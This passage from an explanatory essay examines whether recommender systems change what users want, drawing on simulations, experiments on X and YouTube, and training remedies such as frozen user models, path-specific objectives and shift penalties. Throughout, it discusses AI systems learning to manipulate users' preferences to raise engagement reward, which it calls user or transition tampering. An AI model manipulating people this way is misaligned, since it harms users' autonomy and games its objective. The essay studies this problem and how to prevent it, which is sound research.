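The quantity 1/(pₜ · q)² − 1 shrinks by a factor of (1 + η)² at every step, so her affinity for clips approaches 1 quickly.

The recommender made a poor choice at the start, since she preferred history, but this barely lowers its total score. Its total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1 never exceeds about 0.92, however long she watches. If it had shown her only history, it would also have ended with a nearly perfect score, but she would have ended with the opposite tastes. Dean and Morgenstern point out that maximising affinity is almost trivial for users like this, because the system only has to find something they mildly like and repeat it. Even the item closest to a user's tastes will change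 those tastes if she sees nothing else, unless it matches them exactly. When there are fewer items than users, people with different tastes converge on the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

How much does the shift in preferences depend on the recommender, and how much on the user? In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) compared five recommenders on one kind of simulated user, who has an interest score for each of 100 items. For many items, a click raises the score by a small amount and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. For the others, the effects are reversed. Each recommender showed the user five items at each of 5,000 steps.

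The simulated user's interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew which items would change her most, and this policy also brings in the most clicks in the long run. The second fastest was a recommender that knew her current interests exactly and always showed her the top five items, with no regard for the future. Two that had to learn her interests by trial and error came next. A recommender that chose items at random was the slowest, but her interests still drifted. In this model, the user's response determines whether she drifts at all, and the recommender mostly affects the speed. When Jiang and colleagues kept adding new items at a steady rate, the drift stopped under the random recommender and the two that learned by trial and error, because the user saw each item less often.

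Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real systems use a response to one item to predict responses to similar ones. Their own model, developed at Facebook, includes such predictions. It also assumes that a user always likes items with a positive score a little more than the system predicts, and items with a negative score a little less. If the system predicts a 73 per cent chance that a fairly suggestible user will like a video, the real chance might be 85 per cent. When the system raises its estimate, the real chance rises too and stays above the estimate.

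Kalimeris and colleagues prove from this assumption that the system's expected picture of the user grows more pronounced at every step and never settles. The proof depends heavily on the assumption, which requires the user's tastes to stay more pronounced than the system's picture of them, however often the system updates it. Facebook's (2021) summary of the research accordingly claims amplification only "for certain user behaviors". Kalimeris and colleagues also report a large experiment on a real video recommender, in which showing people less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2 per cent. That result is useful to the company, but it doesn't show whether the ordinary feed had been amplifying anyone's tastes.

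Other assumptions limit the drift. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), opinions run from −1 to 1, and a user's new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her current one and the latest recommendation. Users split into two groups according to which side the recommender comes to favour, but the weight on their original opinions limits how far they move. If the recommender shows users the other side 5 per cent of the time, and recommendations have the same weight as original opinions, the average gap that recommendations create between the groups settles at 0.9. The gap falls to 0.18 when original opinions have nine times the weight of recommendations.

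Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations. Such boredom would reverse the feedback, because each clip would make the next one less welcome. Jiang and colleagues show that interest in an item settles at a stable level if exposure tends to bring it back towards that level, and grows without limit if exposure pushes it further away. The models can therefore make opposite predictions, depending on how people respond to repetition.

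Researchers can try to estimate how recommendations change simulated users' preferences from a platform's logs, or have language models play the users, rather than specify the effect by hand. In the logs, a change in taste is hard to tell apart from better targeting or the departure of bored users. A language model's answers are predictions of how people would react, so researchers still need to compare them with real people's reactions.

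## Do real recommenders change what people want?

Real recommenders change what people watch and which accounts they follow, and in one large experiment on X the feed also changed users' political priorities. There is much less evidence that they change people's tastes for long. Experiments on users also can't easily show whether any company's system has learned to change its users because doing so raises its score.

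### Choices depend on the menu

A user's choice depends on her preferences and on the items she is offered. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write this as

P(x | s, u)

which is the probability that a user with preferences u picks item x from slate s. An investigator can record x and s but has to infer u. If choices change when the slate changes, u may be exactly what it was before.

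Suppose the midnight viewer clicks on half of the celebrity clips she sees and 40 per cent of the history videos. If her feed shows five of each, she clicks on an average of 2.5 clips and 2 history videos, so clips get 56 per cent of her clicks. If the app changes the mix to eight clips and two history videos, clips get 83 per cent. Someone looking only at her clicks might conclude that her taste for clips had grown, even though she is just as likely as before to click on each kind of video she sees.

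Giving everyone an identical menu rules out this explanation, as it does for the rising share of clips in the earlier example. zdgroff proposed such an experiment, which would expose one group but not another to a recommender, then put both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. The alternative is to end the intervention and check whether people still behave differently.

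Persistence is often easier to observe but harder to interpret. A user who followed ten new accounts during an experiment will keep seeing their posts afterward, so her menu has not returned to normal. She may also have learned something. In zdgroff's example, introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes them more likely to click on its later videos without changing what they want. A change in taste can also be real even if it fades a week after the experiment.

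### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between its algorithmic "For you" feed and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run a field experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed both the initial and final surveys.

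About three quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching it on and switching it off.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
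| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Switching the algorithm on made a difference in every row, while switching it off had no effect distinguishable from chance. People who switched it on were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The effects came mainly from Republicans and Independents. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

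The survey gave everyone an identical menu of policy areas to rank, whatever they had seen in their feeds, so the different rankings can't simply reflect different options. This is good evidence that a real recommender changed people's stated preferences.

It is less clear that the algorithm changed what users care about. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more conservative posts (17 per cent of posts against 15) and far fewer from news organisations (11 per cent against 27). Someone who sees more posts about crime may come to believe that there is more crime, and rank crime as a higher priority without valuing safety any more than before. One commenter on zdgroff's question thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on.

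Users who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative political activists, but the algorithm had also shown them more of these accounts. They may have discovered accounts they would have liked anyway. To tell this apart from a change in taste, researchers would need to offer both groups the same list of unfamiliar accounts and see which ones they followed.

Whatever the reason for these choices, they alter what people see later. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of both groups at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for users who had switched the algorithm on than for users who had never switched. The algorithm would therefore still influence what these users saw after they turned it off, through the accounts it had led them to follow. The exact size of the difference is uncertain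 because the comparison covers only the smaller group who ran a browser extension that recorded their feeds.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that initial exposure has persistent effects on attitudes as well. Their evidence is indirect. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm off held much the same views and followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who had kept it on. Those who had switched it on ended up close to both groups. We would expect this if the algorithm changes people fairly early and the change lasts.

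But nobody had randomly assigned the long-standing users to the algorithmic feed, and they may have held these views before they used it. People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm. The researchers found the same asymmetry after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for some users, switch it off again, and survey them months later, but the experiment ended before the last step.

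The asymmetry also matters for how we read earlier work. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues report, Guess and colleagues (2023) found that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The X experiment found the same lack of effect when people switched the algorithm off, even though switching it on did have an effect. The Meta result, which many readers took as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence, is therefore equally compatible with an earlier influence that persisted and with no earlier influence.

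### Choices and attitudes on YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of choices changing with the recommendations. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants saw a starting video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. Half of the participants got balanced recommendations, with two liberal and two conservative videos. The others got slanted recommendations, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the opposite side.

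Conservatives given slanted menus chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives given balanced ones. Liberals given slanted menus chose liberal videos 6 points more often than liberals given balanced ones. These differences don't necessarily mean that people's preferences had become more partisan.

We can check this by asking what someone with no preferences at all would do. Suppose she starts with a conservative video and always picks at random. Her first slanted menu has three conservative videos out of four, so her chance of picking one is 75 per cent. Her second menu depends on that pick, and her chance is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent. For the third and fourth choices it falls to about 56 and 53 per cent. The average is 62 per cent, against 50 per cent with balanced menus. The slant of the menu would therefore produce a gap of 12 points by itself,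 and no participant's taste needs to have moved. (Participants did have tastes. In every group, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side about 4 to 5 points more often than random choice would predict.)

The experiments also included something close to a same-menu test. The researchers randomly assigned political moderates a liberal or a conservative starting video. Among those who then saw balanced menus, the two groups were equally likely to choose liberal videos, so one video had not measurably changed what they wanted to watch next. With slanted menus, the starting video did affect later choices, but it also determined which videos were offered.

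Attitudes moved very little on Liu and colleagues' scale, which ran from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In most groups, slanted menus had no detectable effect. The exceptions were both in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at one level made no detectable difference to participants' attitudes.

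Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news made people watch more of it but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

These experiments altered the recommendations that people received. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) instead used bots to measure how partisan YouTube's own recommendations were. It drew on the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation beside the current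 video.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those seen by the account that copied the person. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the account had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They stayed on the homepage for longer, especially for accounts that had watched 120.

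Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. They define a user's preference as the gap between the videos she watched and the ones the recommender would have chosen. But she was using YouTube before the recording began, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the preference they measured. If the feed had spent years giving someone a taste for partisan videos and then begun to recommend milder ones, the experiment would have produced the same result, a strong preference and a moderating algorithm. The study is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was steering partisan viewers towards ever more partisan videos in 2021 and 2022, but because bots have no tastes, it can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes.

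### When exposure creates lasting demand

Experiments outside social media offer a cleaner test of whether exposure can create demand. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and tracked them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead students to look up politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did. Students kept reading blocked websites after the incentive ended, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the experiment, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

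This result passes both tests. After the encouragement stopped, students who had received it used the internet differently from students who had received access alone, even though both groups had the same access. The wider menu can't explain the difference, since it had made no difference without encouragement.

The students' beliefs might explain the lasting demand, though. According to Stanford SCCEI, students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and were more pessimistic about China's economy. They may also have read more foreign news because they learned it was more useful than they had thought. The experiment shows that exposure can create lasting demand, but not how much of that demand comes from taste and how much from knowledge.

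Demand does not always last. Broockman and Kalla (2022) paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The viewers' beliefs and attitudes changed, but most of them returned to their old habits once the payments ended, and the changes largely faded. The results may differ because Fox viewers already knew about CNN and had decided against it, whereas many of the students were trying something for the first time. If so, recommenders should have their most lasting effects when they introduce people to things they have never tried. The follow choices on X would fit this pattern, since following an account takes one tap and brings in its posts from then on.

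A recommender can also change how much people want to use the platform. Economists call an activity habit-forming if doing it today makes a person want to do it more tomorrow. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this by paying people to use social media less for a limited period. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, when their options were much the same as before the experiment. This suggests that part of the usual demand for social media comes from past use.

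It concerns the amount of use, not the kind of content, so it isn't evidence that feeds make people more partisan or fonder of celebrity clips. But if watching for an hour tonight makes the midnight viewer want to watch longer tomorrow, a system with a long horizon can have an incentive to encourage the habit, even if her taste for one video over another never changes.

### Why the effects on attitudes are often small

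Participants in the YouTube experiments watched for an average of only 23 minutes, whereas radicalisation, if it happens, presumably takes months or years. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out effects of long exposure, but they give good reasons to think attitudes could have changed in 23 minutes. They reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal that published their work and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds. Many of those experiments changed people's attitudes. In their own data, the choice of starting video had some effect on moderates, so their survey could detect a change.

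The small difference in what participants watched may have been a bigger problem than the short duration. When menus changed the share of liberal videos by 12 percentage points over four choices, the difference averaged about half a video, or about a quarter of a video for liberal participants. A persuasion experiment usually compares people who have seen a message with people who have not, but here most participants saw videos from both sides whichever menu they had. This is realistic, because people on YouTube can also choose, but it means we can infer little from a small effect on attitudes about what much more one-sided viewing would do. The fourth experiment removed participants' choice and still found no effect from increasingly extreme videos, though it too was short.

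Small effects are also hard to detect, because finding an effect half as large with the same confidence takes about four times as many participants. Each of the first three YouTube experiments recruited around 2,500 people and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the attitude scale. Detecting an effect of 0.01 would require between four and sixteen times as many people, and Liu and colleagues say they were already near the limit of how many they could recruit for such a long task. An effect of 0.01 per session would hardly matter if it wore off before the next session, but if it accumulated over ten sessions, it would be twice the largest effect they found from a slanted menu. An experiment with one session can't distinguish these cases.

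There may also be effects that no comparison between individual users can reveal. Economists call these general equilibrium effects, which arise when a change affects everyone and people adjust to one another. Suppose a platform's algorithm rewards outrage and journalists learn to write accordingly. If an experimenter gives one user a chronological feed, she still reads posts by those journalists, as do the users in the comparison group, so the comparison does not capture the influence of those posts. Liu and colleagues raise a version of this point about their own experiments, which hold the supply of videos largely fixed, while real creators respond to what audiences watch. These effects could also be good, for example if a platform-wide change led creators to make better videos.

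Finally, the true effects may be small. A null result does not always mean that the experiment failed, especially when the estimates are precise. In the first YouTube experiment, the data were compatible with slanted menus moving conservatives by at most 0.04 on the attitude scale, which Liu and colleagues translate as about 16 per cent of them moving one step on each five-point question. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that recommendations radicalise most viewers in an evening. Recommendations could still strongly affect a small group, which would barely change the average, or slowly influence many people.

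The X experiment is compatible with these results. It lasted seven weeks instead of 23 minutes, used the platform's own feed, and found modest effects on opinions about current events but none on party identity. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party identity is too rigid to change over a short period. They also cite Piccardi and colleagues (2025), who moved posts expressing hostility towards the other party up or down in people's X feeds and found that this affected users' feelings about that party. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed can influence its users, and that how much depends on what it shows, for how long, and whether they have seen it before.

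### Has a deployed system learned to change its users?

If X's algorithm did make some users more conservative, it could have done so without gaining anything from the change. In the experiment, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. A myopic recommender could produce this pattern and still influence its users, as in the simulations. So could a company that preferred conservative content for its own reasons. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects can depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

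Russell's claim is stronger, since it requires that training selected the policy partly because the policy changes users. Randomly assigning people to feeds can show how a policy affects them, but not why training produced it. None of the experiments described here is evidence that a deployed system has learned to change preferences because doing so increases its reward.

Companies do train recommenders to optimize for more than the next click, which is some reason to take seriously the possibility that they change what people want. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere on reinforcement learning for recommendation, and say it has led to significant gains in real use. A commenter on zdgroff's question cited an experiment in which Facebook used deep reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. The commenter thought the choice of method implied at least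 some short-term planning, but added that a myopic method might have worked just as well. A longer horizon does not by itself show that a recommender has an incentive to change users, let alone that it pursues one.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured". The X experiment has since measured how one real feed influenced political attitudes, but it did not examine whether the system had learned to seek that influence.

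The YouTube bots provide slight evidence against the claim that recommenders learn to make partisan viewers more extreme. A system that had learned to do this would presumably show more extreme videos to partisan viewers and to bots alike, since it has no way to detect that the bots' tastes are fixed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found the opposite on average, and the gap between the bots and the real viewers stayed almost the same over the 60 videos. But the study covered only political content on desktop computers, and its sessions may have been too short to reveal a slow strategy. A system could also gain from changes unrelated to politics, such as a stronger habit of watching.

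A better test would check whether a system gives up immediate clicks to get more later. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that people are very likely to click on and one that gets fewer clicks but makes those who do click more polarised. A myopic system, which maximises only immediate clicks, would show the first. If a system kept showing the second, mainly to users whose later clicks made up for the loss, this would suggest that it was changing users to get those later clicks. Even then, the investigator would have to rule out ordinary reasons for showing less popular items, such as adding variety or learning what a new user likes.

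An outsider can't easily run this test, because it requires the system's predictions for items it didn't show as well as those it did. The platform has these predictions. It could also train a second system on simulated users whose tastes stay fixed, as in the counterfactual test, though it would first need a reliable model of how its real users' tastes change.

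## Can training methods remove the incentive to change users?

Engineers can try to train a recommender that would gain nothing by changing its users, whether or not any company's system has learned to do so. The simplest idea is to make the recommender myopic, so that it ignores future rewards. In the outrage example, this is enough to stop it from ever showing the first outrage clip.

### Shorter and longer horizons

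Researchers have given conflicting advice about the horizon. Krueger and colleagues favoured keeping systems myopic, but other writers described one-step systems that still gain by influencing people. A 2019 presentation by Chen on YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon can remove some harmful incentives. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 work on changing reward functions reconciles these views by arguing that the horizon affects which kinds of influence are possible, whether influence is rewarded, and whether the score reflects its long-term downsides.

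In the outrage example, changing the user takes ten clips. A system trained on sessions of ten items or fewer never gets a click from the change, so it can't learn from training that the change is worthwhile. In a session of 12 items, changing her would bring some extra clicks, but fewer than the system gave up to change her. In sessions longer than 15 items, the extra clicks outnumber the lost ones.

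A shorter horizon is not always safer. Carroll and colleagues also describe a user who trusts her feed until it shows her clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article delivers. She then becomes disillusioned and clicks less. We invented the click rates below and assume that her trust never returns.

| | Clickbait | Ordinary news |
|---|---|---|
| While she trusts the feed | 50% | 40% |
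| Once she is disillusioned | 25% | 20% |

A one-step system always shows clickbait, because clickbait gets more clicks in both rows. Over ten items it collects 2.75 clicks, whereas ordinary news would have brought in 4. The system has damaged her trust and lost clicks as a result, but the loss falls outside its horizon. Looking two items ahead would be enough to prevent this, since news followed by clickbait earns 0.9 clicks and clickbait followed by more clickbait earns 0.75. (What changes here is arguably her belief about the feed and not her taste. The model covers anything that affects how she evaluates an item.)

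Even the best plan for a session of fixed length ends with clickbait, because clickbait shown last can't reduce clicks on later items. A system that makes a new two-item plan before every choice avoids this, because it shows only the first item of each plan.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. But they warn that a longer horizon may also let a system learn how to make people addicted. If the harm from clickbait takes a month to appear and creating a new habit yields a net gain in reward within a week, no horizon avoids both problems. They also construct an artificial case in which influencing users is the best policy for every odd horizon and a bad one for every even horizon.

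It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video according to how long it predicted the whole viewing session would last. It made one choice at a time, but its target included everything the user watched afterwards in that session. Similarly, a system that predicted the midnight viewer's total watch time over three nights would choose the history series (25 minutes) over the clip (20 minutes) without planning beyond the first night.

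Retraining extends the effect because each new version learns from sessions that the previous version shaped and improves on that version's choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated deployment and retraining lead to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. Setting the horizon to one step therefore achieves little if the reward itself measures a long stretch of behaviour.

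### A frozen model of the user

A truly myopic system also loses the good uses of foresight, such as showing the history series. Everitt and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to keep the long horizon. The engineer builds a model of what the user likes, stops updating it, and rewards the recommender for the engagement the model predicts instead of the engagement that occurs.

A recommender has no direct incentive to change a user if its reward comes from a model of her that was frozen before she saw the first outrage clip. The model predicts that she will click on 20 per cent of outrage clips and 30 per cent of varied news, whatever happens to her later. A hundred outrage clips therefore score 20, and a hundred items of varied news score 30. If the reward came from actual clicks, the outrage clips would score 47, because seeing them would make her more likely to click on later ones.

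But people also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics on her own and clicks more often on the few political items she is shown. A system that relied on the old model would keep recommending politics as rarely as before.

Freezing the model stops the system from gaining when the user changes, but it also hides harm, because the system's score no longer falls when she changes for the worse. Suppose an engineer freezes the model while the clickbait user still trusts her feed. The model will always predict a 50 per cent click rate for clickbait and 40 per cent for news, so the system will show clickbait however long its horizon. Over ten items its score will be 5, although she will click only 2.75 times on average. Carroll and colleagues get the same result in their version of the example, where a system that maximises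 reward by the user's initial preferences always chooses clickbait.

The point at which the engineer freezes the model also matters. Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Bob who might already be a conspiracy theorist at that point and want to see more conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest, the system's best policy would be to draw him back in, against his new wishes. Entrenching preferences that someone held at one time is called preference lock-in.

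An engineer could refit the model every month, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a user whose preference is locked in may express it again. Regular updates can also bring back the incentive to change users. If training counts rewards earned after the next update, the system can gain by changing the user before that update.

### Why most remedies for reward tampering do not transfer

An older line of research examines systems that raise their scores by interfering with their own reward functions. For example, a cleaning robot might edit the file that sets how many points it loses for leaving dust. Researchers call this reward tampering and have proposed several remedies. A recommender that changes its users looks like another case, since the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns a reward.

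Kasirzadeh and Evans think this is a mistake, because user tampering leaves the reward formula intact. The user is part of the environment in which the system acts, so changing her affects how one situation leads to the next. They call this "transition tampering".

The distinction matters because most of the remedies assume uninformativity, which means that the hidden facts that determine the correct reward don't affect what happens next in the environment. This is plausible for the robot, since what its owner really wants doesn't affect where the dust settles. In a feed, the hidden facts are the user's interests, which strongly affect whether she clicks. An engineer could satisfy the assumption only by removing her responses from the system's records, but then the system couldn't learn which recommendations succeed.

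The remedies also assume a correct reward that the system's actions can't alter. The robot's owner, for example, still wants a clean floor after the robot has edited the file. But recommendations can change a user's interests, so there may be no unchanged standard to return to.

Kasirzadeh and Evans find one remedy that doesn't need uninformativity, and it amounts to the frozen model. They ask how anyone could build a detailed enough model of a user's preferences, and how it could keep up with natural changes in her interests without relying on her actual behaviour, which the recommender influences.

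### Ignoring rewards that come through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, accept that preferences affect what happens next. They divide the system's environment into a robust part and a *delicate* part. Something is delicate if it is hard to say which of its states deserve a reward and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it. For example, few people would want an engineer to score each set of political beliefs a person could hold, so Farquhar and colleagues try to remove any incentive for the system to influence those beliefs.

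Ordinary training credits an action with all the reward that it causes. A path-specific objective leaves out the reward that comes through the delicate part. Write a for a possible recommendation, ā for a default one, Z(a) for the way the user's preferences would develop after a, and R for total reward. The two scores are

ordinary: E[R(a, Z(a))]

path-specific: E[R(a, Z(ā))]

where E means the expected value. The path-specific score asks how many clicks a would get from a user whose preferences had developed as they would have after ā. If a is a run of a hundred outrage clips and ā is varied news, the ordinary score is 47 and the path-specific score is 20.

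To choose Z(ā), Farquhar and colleagues prefer simulating a trusted default policy to see how preferences develop under it. If that is impossible, the engineer can use a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume they stay the same. The frozen model is a special case of the last option.

They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position counts as delicate, the agent gets no credit for clearing the path and takes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. (Nothing in the objective tells it to help them out.)

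If the calculation restarts from the user's current preferences at each decision, the recommender can respond to someone who has taken up politics on her own, unlike one that uses a permanently frozen model. However, it will respond in the same way to an interest that its earlier recommendations happened to produce.

Removing the incentive doesn't remove side effects, which is a serious limitation. In the version of the outrage example where the clips start at 35 per cent, the path-specific objective still favours them, and the user still changes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be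 fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service from Krueger's group. They treated users' interests as delicate, but treated how often each type of user visited as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They kept the population-based training but changed the score that decided which programs to replace, so that it counted the clicks each program would have received if users' interests had followed a baseline.

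They tried three baselines, in which interests stayed at their starting values, followed a simple rule for gradual drift, or developed as they would under random recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the random-policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy hardly suffered, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. (Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later.)

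None of the methods stopped the drift, because the simulation's rules produce some drift even when recommendations are random. An accurate recommender also tends to show a user the same topic repeatedly, which makes her interests shift faster whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change them. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the method weakens the incentive to change users.

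No one can measure the path-specific score directly outside a simulation, because that would require a user who had seen a hundred outrage clips but whose preferences had developed as if she had seen varied news. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no experiment can identify path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. An engineer has to calculate them in a simulation, which requires a model of how users' preferences change.

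### Penalising shifts

In their 2022 work, Carroll and colleagues try to learn such a model from a platform's logs. Since the logs contain slates and choices but not preferences, the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train a neural network to infer the preferences:

P(choice | history, slate) = Σ P(choice | slate, u) × P(u | history)

The sum runs over the possible preferences u. The assumed rule supplies the first factor, and the network learns the second. Suppose the network gives a user a 70 per cent chance of being a clip fan and a 30 per cent chance of being a history fan. On a balanced slate, a clip fan picks a clip 80 per cent of the time and a history fan 20 per cent. The predicted chance that the user picks a clip is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 per cent. When such predictions are wrong, training adjusts how the network infers preferences from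 a user's history.

The engineer can then test a recommender before any real user sees it. The network estimates a user's next preferences, the new recommender offers a slate, the model simulates her choice, and the program adds that choice to her history. Repeating these steps for many users gives a forecast of how the recommender would change their preferences. The forecast is more likely to be reliable if the logs come from many different recommenders, because the new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the logs.

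Carroll and colleagues decide which changes to discourage using two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the "natural" shifts that would have occurred without the recommender's influence. Ideally, these shifts would be the changes in someone who had access to all the content and could take it all in. Nobody can collect such data, so Carroll and colleagues approximate it with a recommender that chooses at random.

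The new system is trained to maximise the total over time of

r(uₜ) + ν₁r(u₀) + ν₂r(uₜ′)

where r is the engagement value of the items the user chooses under the new recommender. The first term measures it by her preferences at the time, uₜ, the second by her initial preferences, u₀, and the third by the preferences she would have had under random recommendations, uₜ′. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count. The system loses points if it leads her to choose things that she would not have valued without its influence.

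Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, giving all three terms equal weight. The table shows results for recommenders that trained directly on these users. Each figure is a total for one user, averaged over 1,000 simulated interactions.

| Training | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
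| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, the same kind of system scored 6.21 by initial preferences, but its engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, though a company that depends on engagement might not consider the loss slight.

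Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a simulated environment in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that not all real settings will have this property. Simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Their choices were less random in two regions of the range of possible preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there. The results therefore show that the penalty can work when there is manipulation to prevent, but not how often real recommenders need it. The penalised system was trained on the sum of the three measures, so it was expected to do best on that sum.

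A company would have to train on a learned model of its users, because it could not know how their preferences actually change. When Carroll and colleagues trained a penalised system this way and tested it on the original simulated users, it scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences. These scores were close to those it achieved when trained directly on the simulated users, so errors in the learned model did not greatly reduce its performance.

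The model was less reliable as a measure of harm. For the unpenalised long-horizon system in the table, it estimated scores of 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by "natural" preferences, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, so it could help an engineer choose between them. But an engineer who planned to reject any system with a negative score would have accepted the manipulative one.

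Real users would be harder to model than simulated ones whose rules the researchers wrote. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed link between preferences and choices was somewhat wrong. But they expect real preferences to depend on many more beliefs about the world, and the model might need much more varied data to capture them.

The penalty can also backfire. Suppose we apply it to the clickbait user, with equal weights and ordinary news as the baseline. Once she is disillusioned, each clickbait item scores 0.25 by her current preferences and 0.5 by each of the other two measures, for a total of 1.25. If the feed had shown her only news, each item would have scored 0.4 on each measure, for a total of 1.2. A long-horizon system that would have avoided clickbait without the penalty therefore chooses it with the penalty, because two of the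 three measures still score items as if she trusted the feed. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues found a similar flaw in an objective based entirely on natural shifts, which also leads to clickbait in their example.

### Choosing a baseline and which preferences to protect

All these methods require someone to choose a baseline against which to compare a recommender's effects. An engineer can train a myopic system without a baseline, but needs one to check whether the system has changed its users. In theory the baseline could be a system that does nothing, but a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks items by upvotes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

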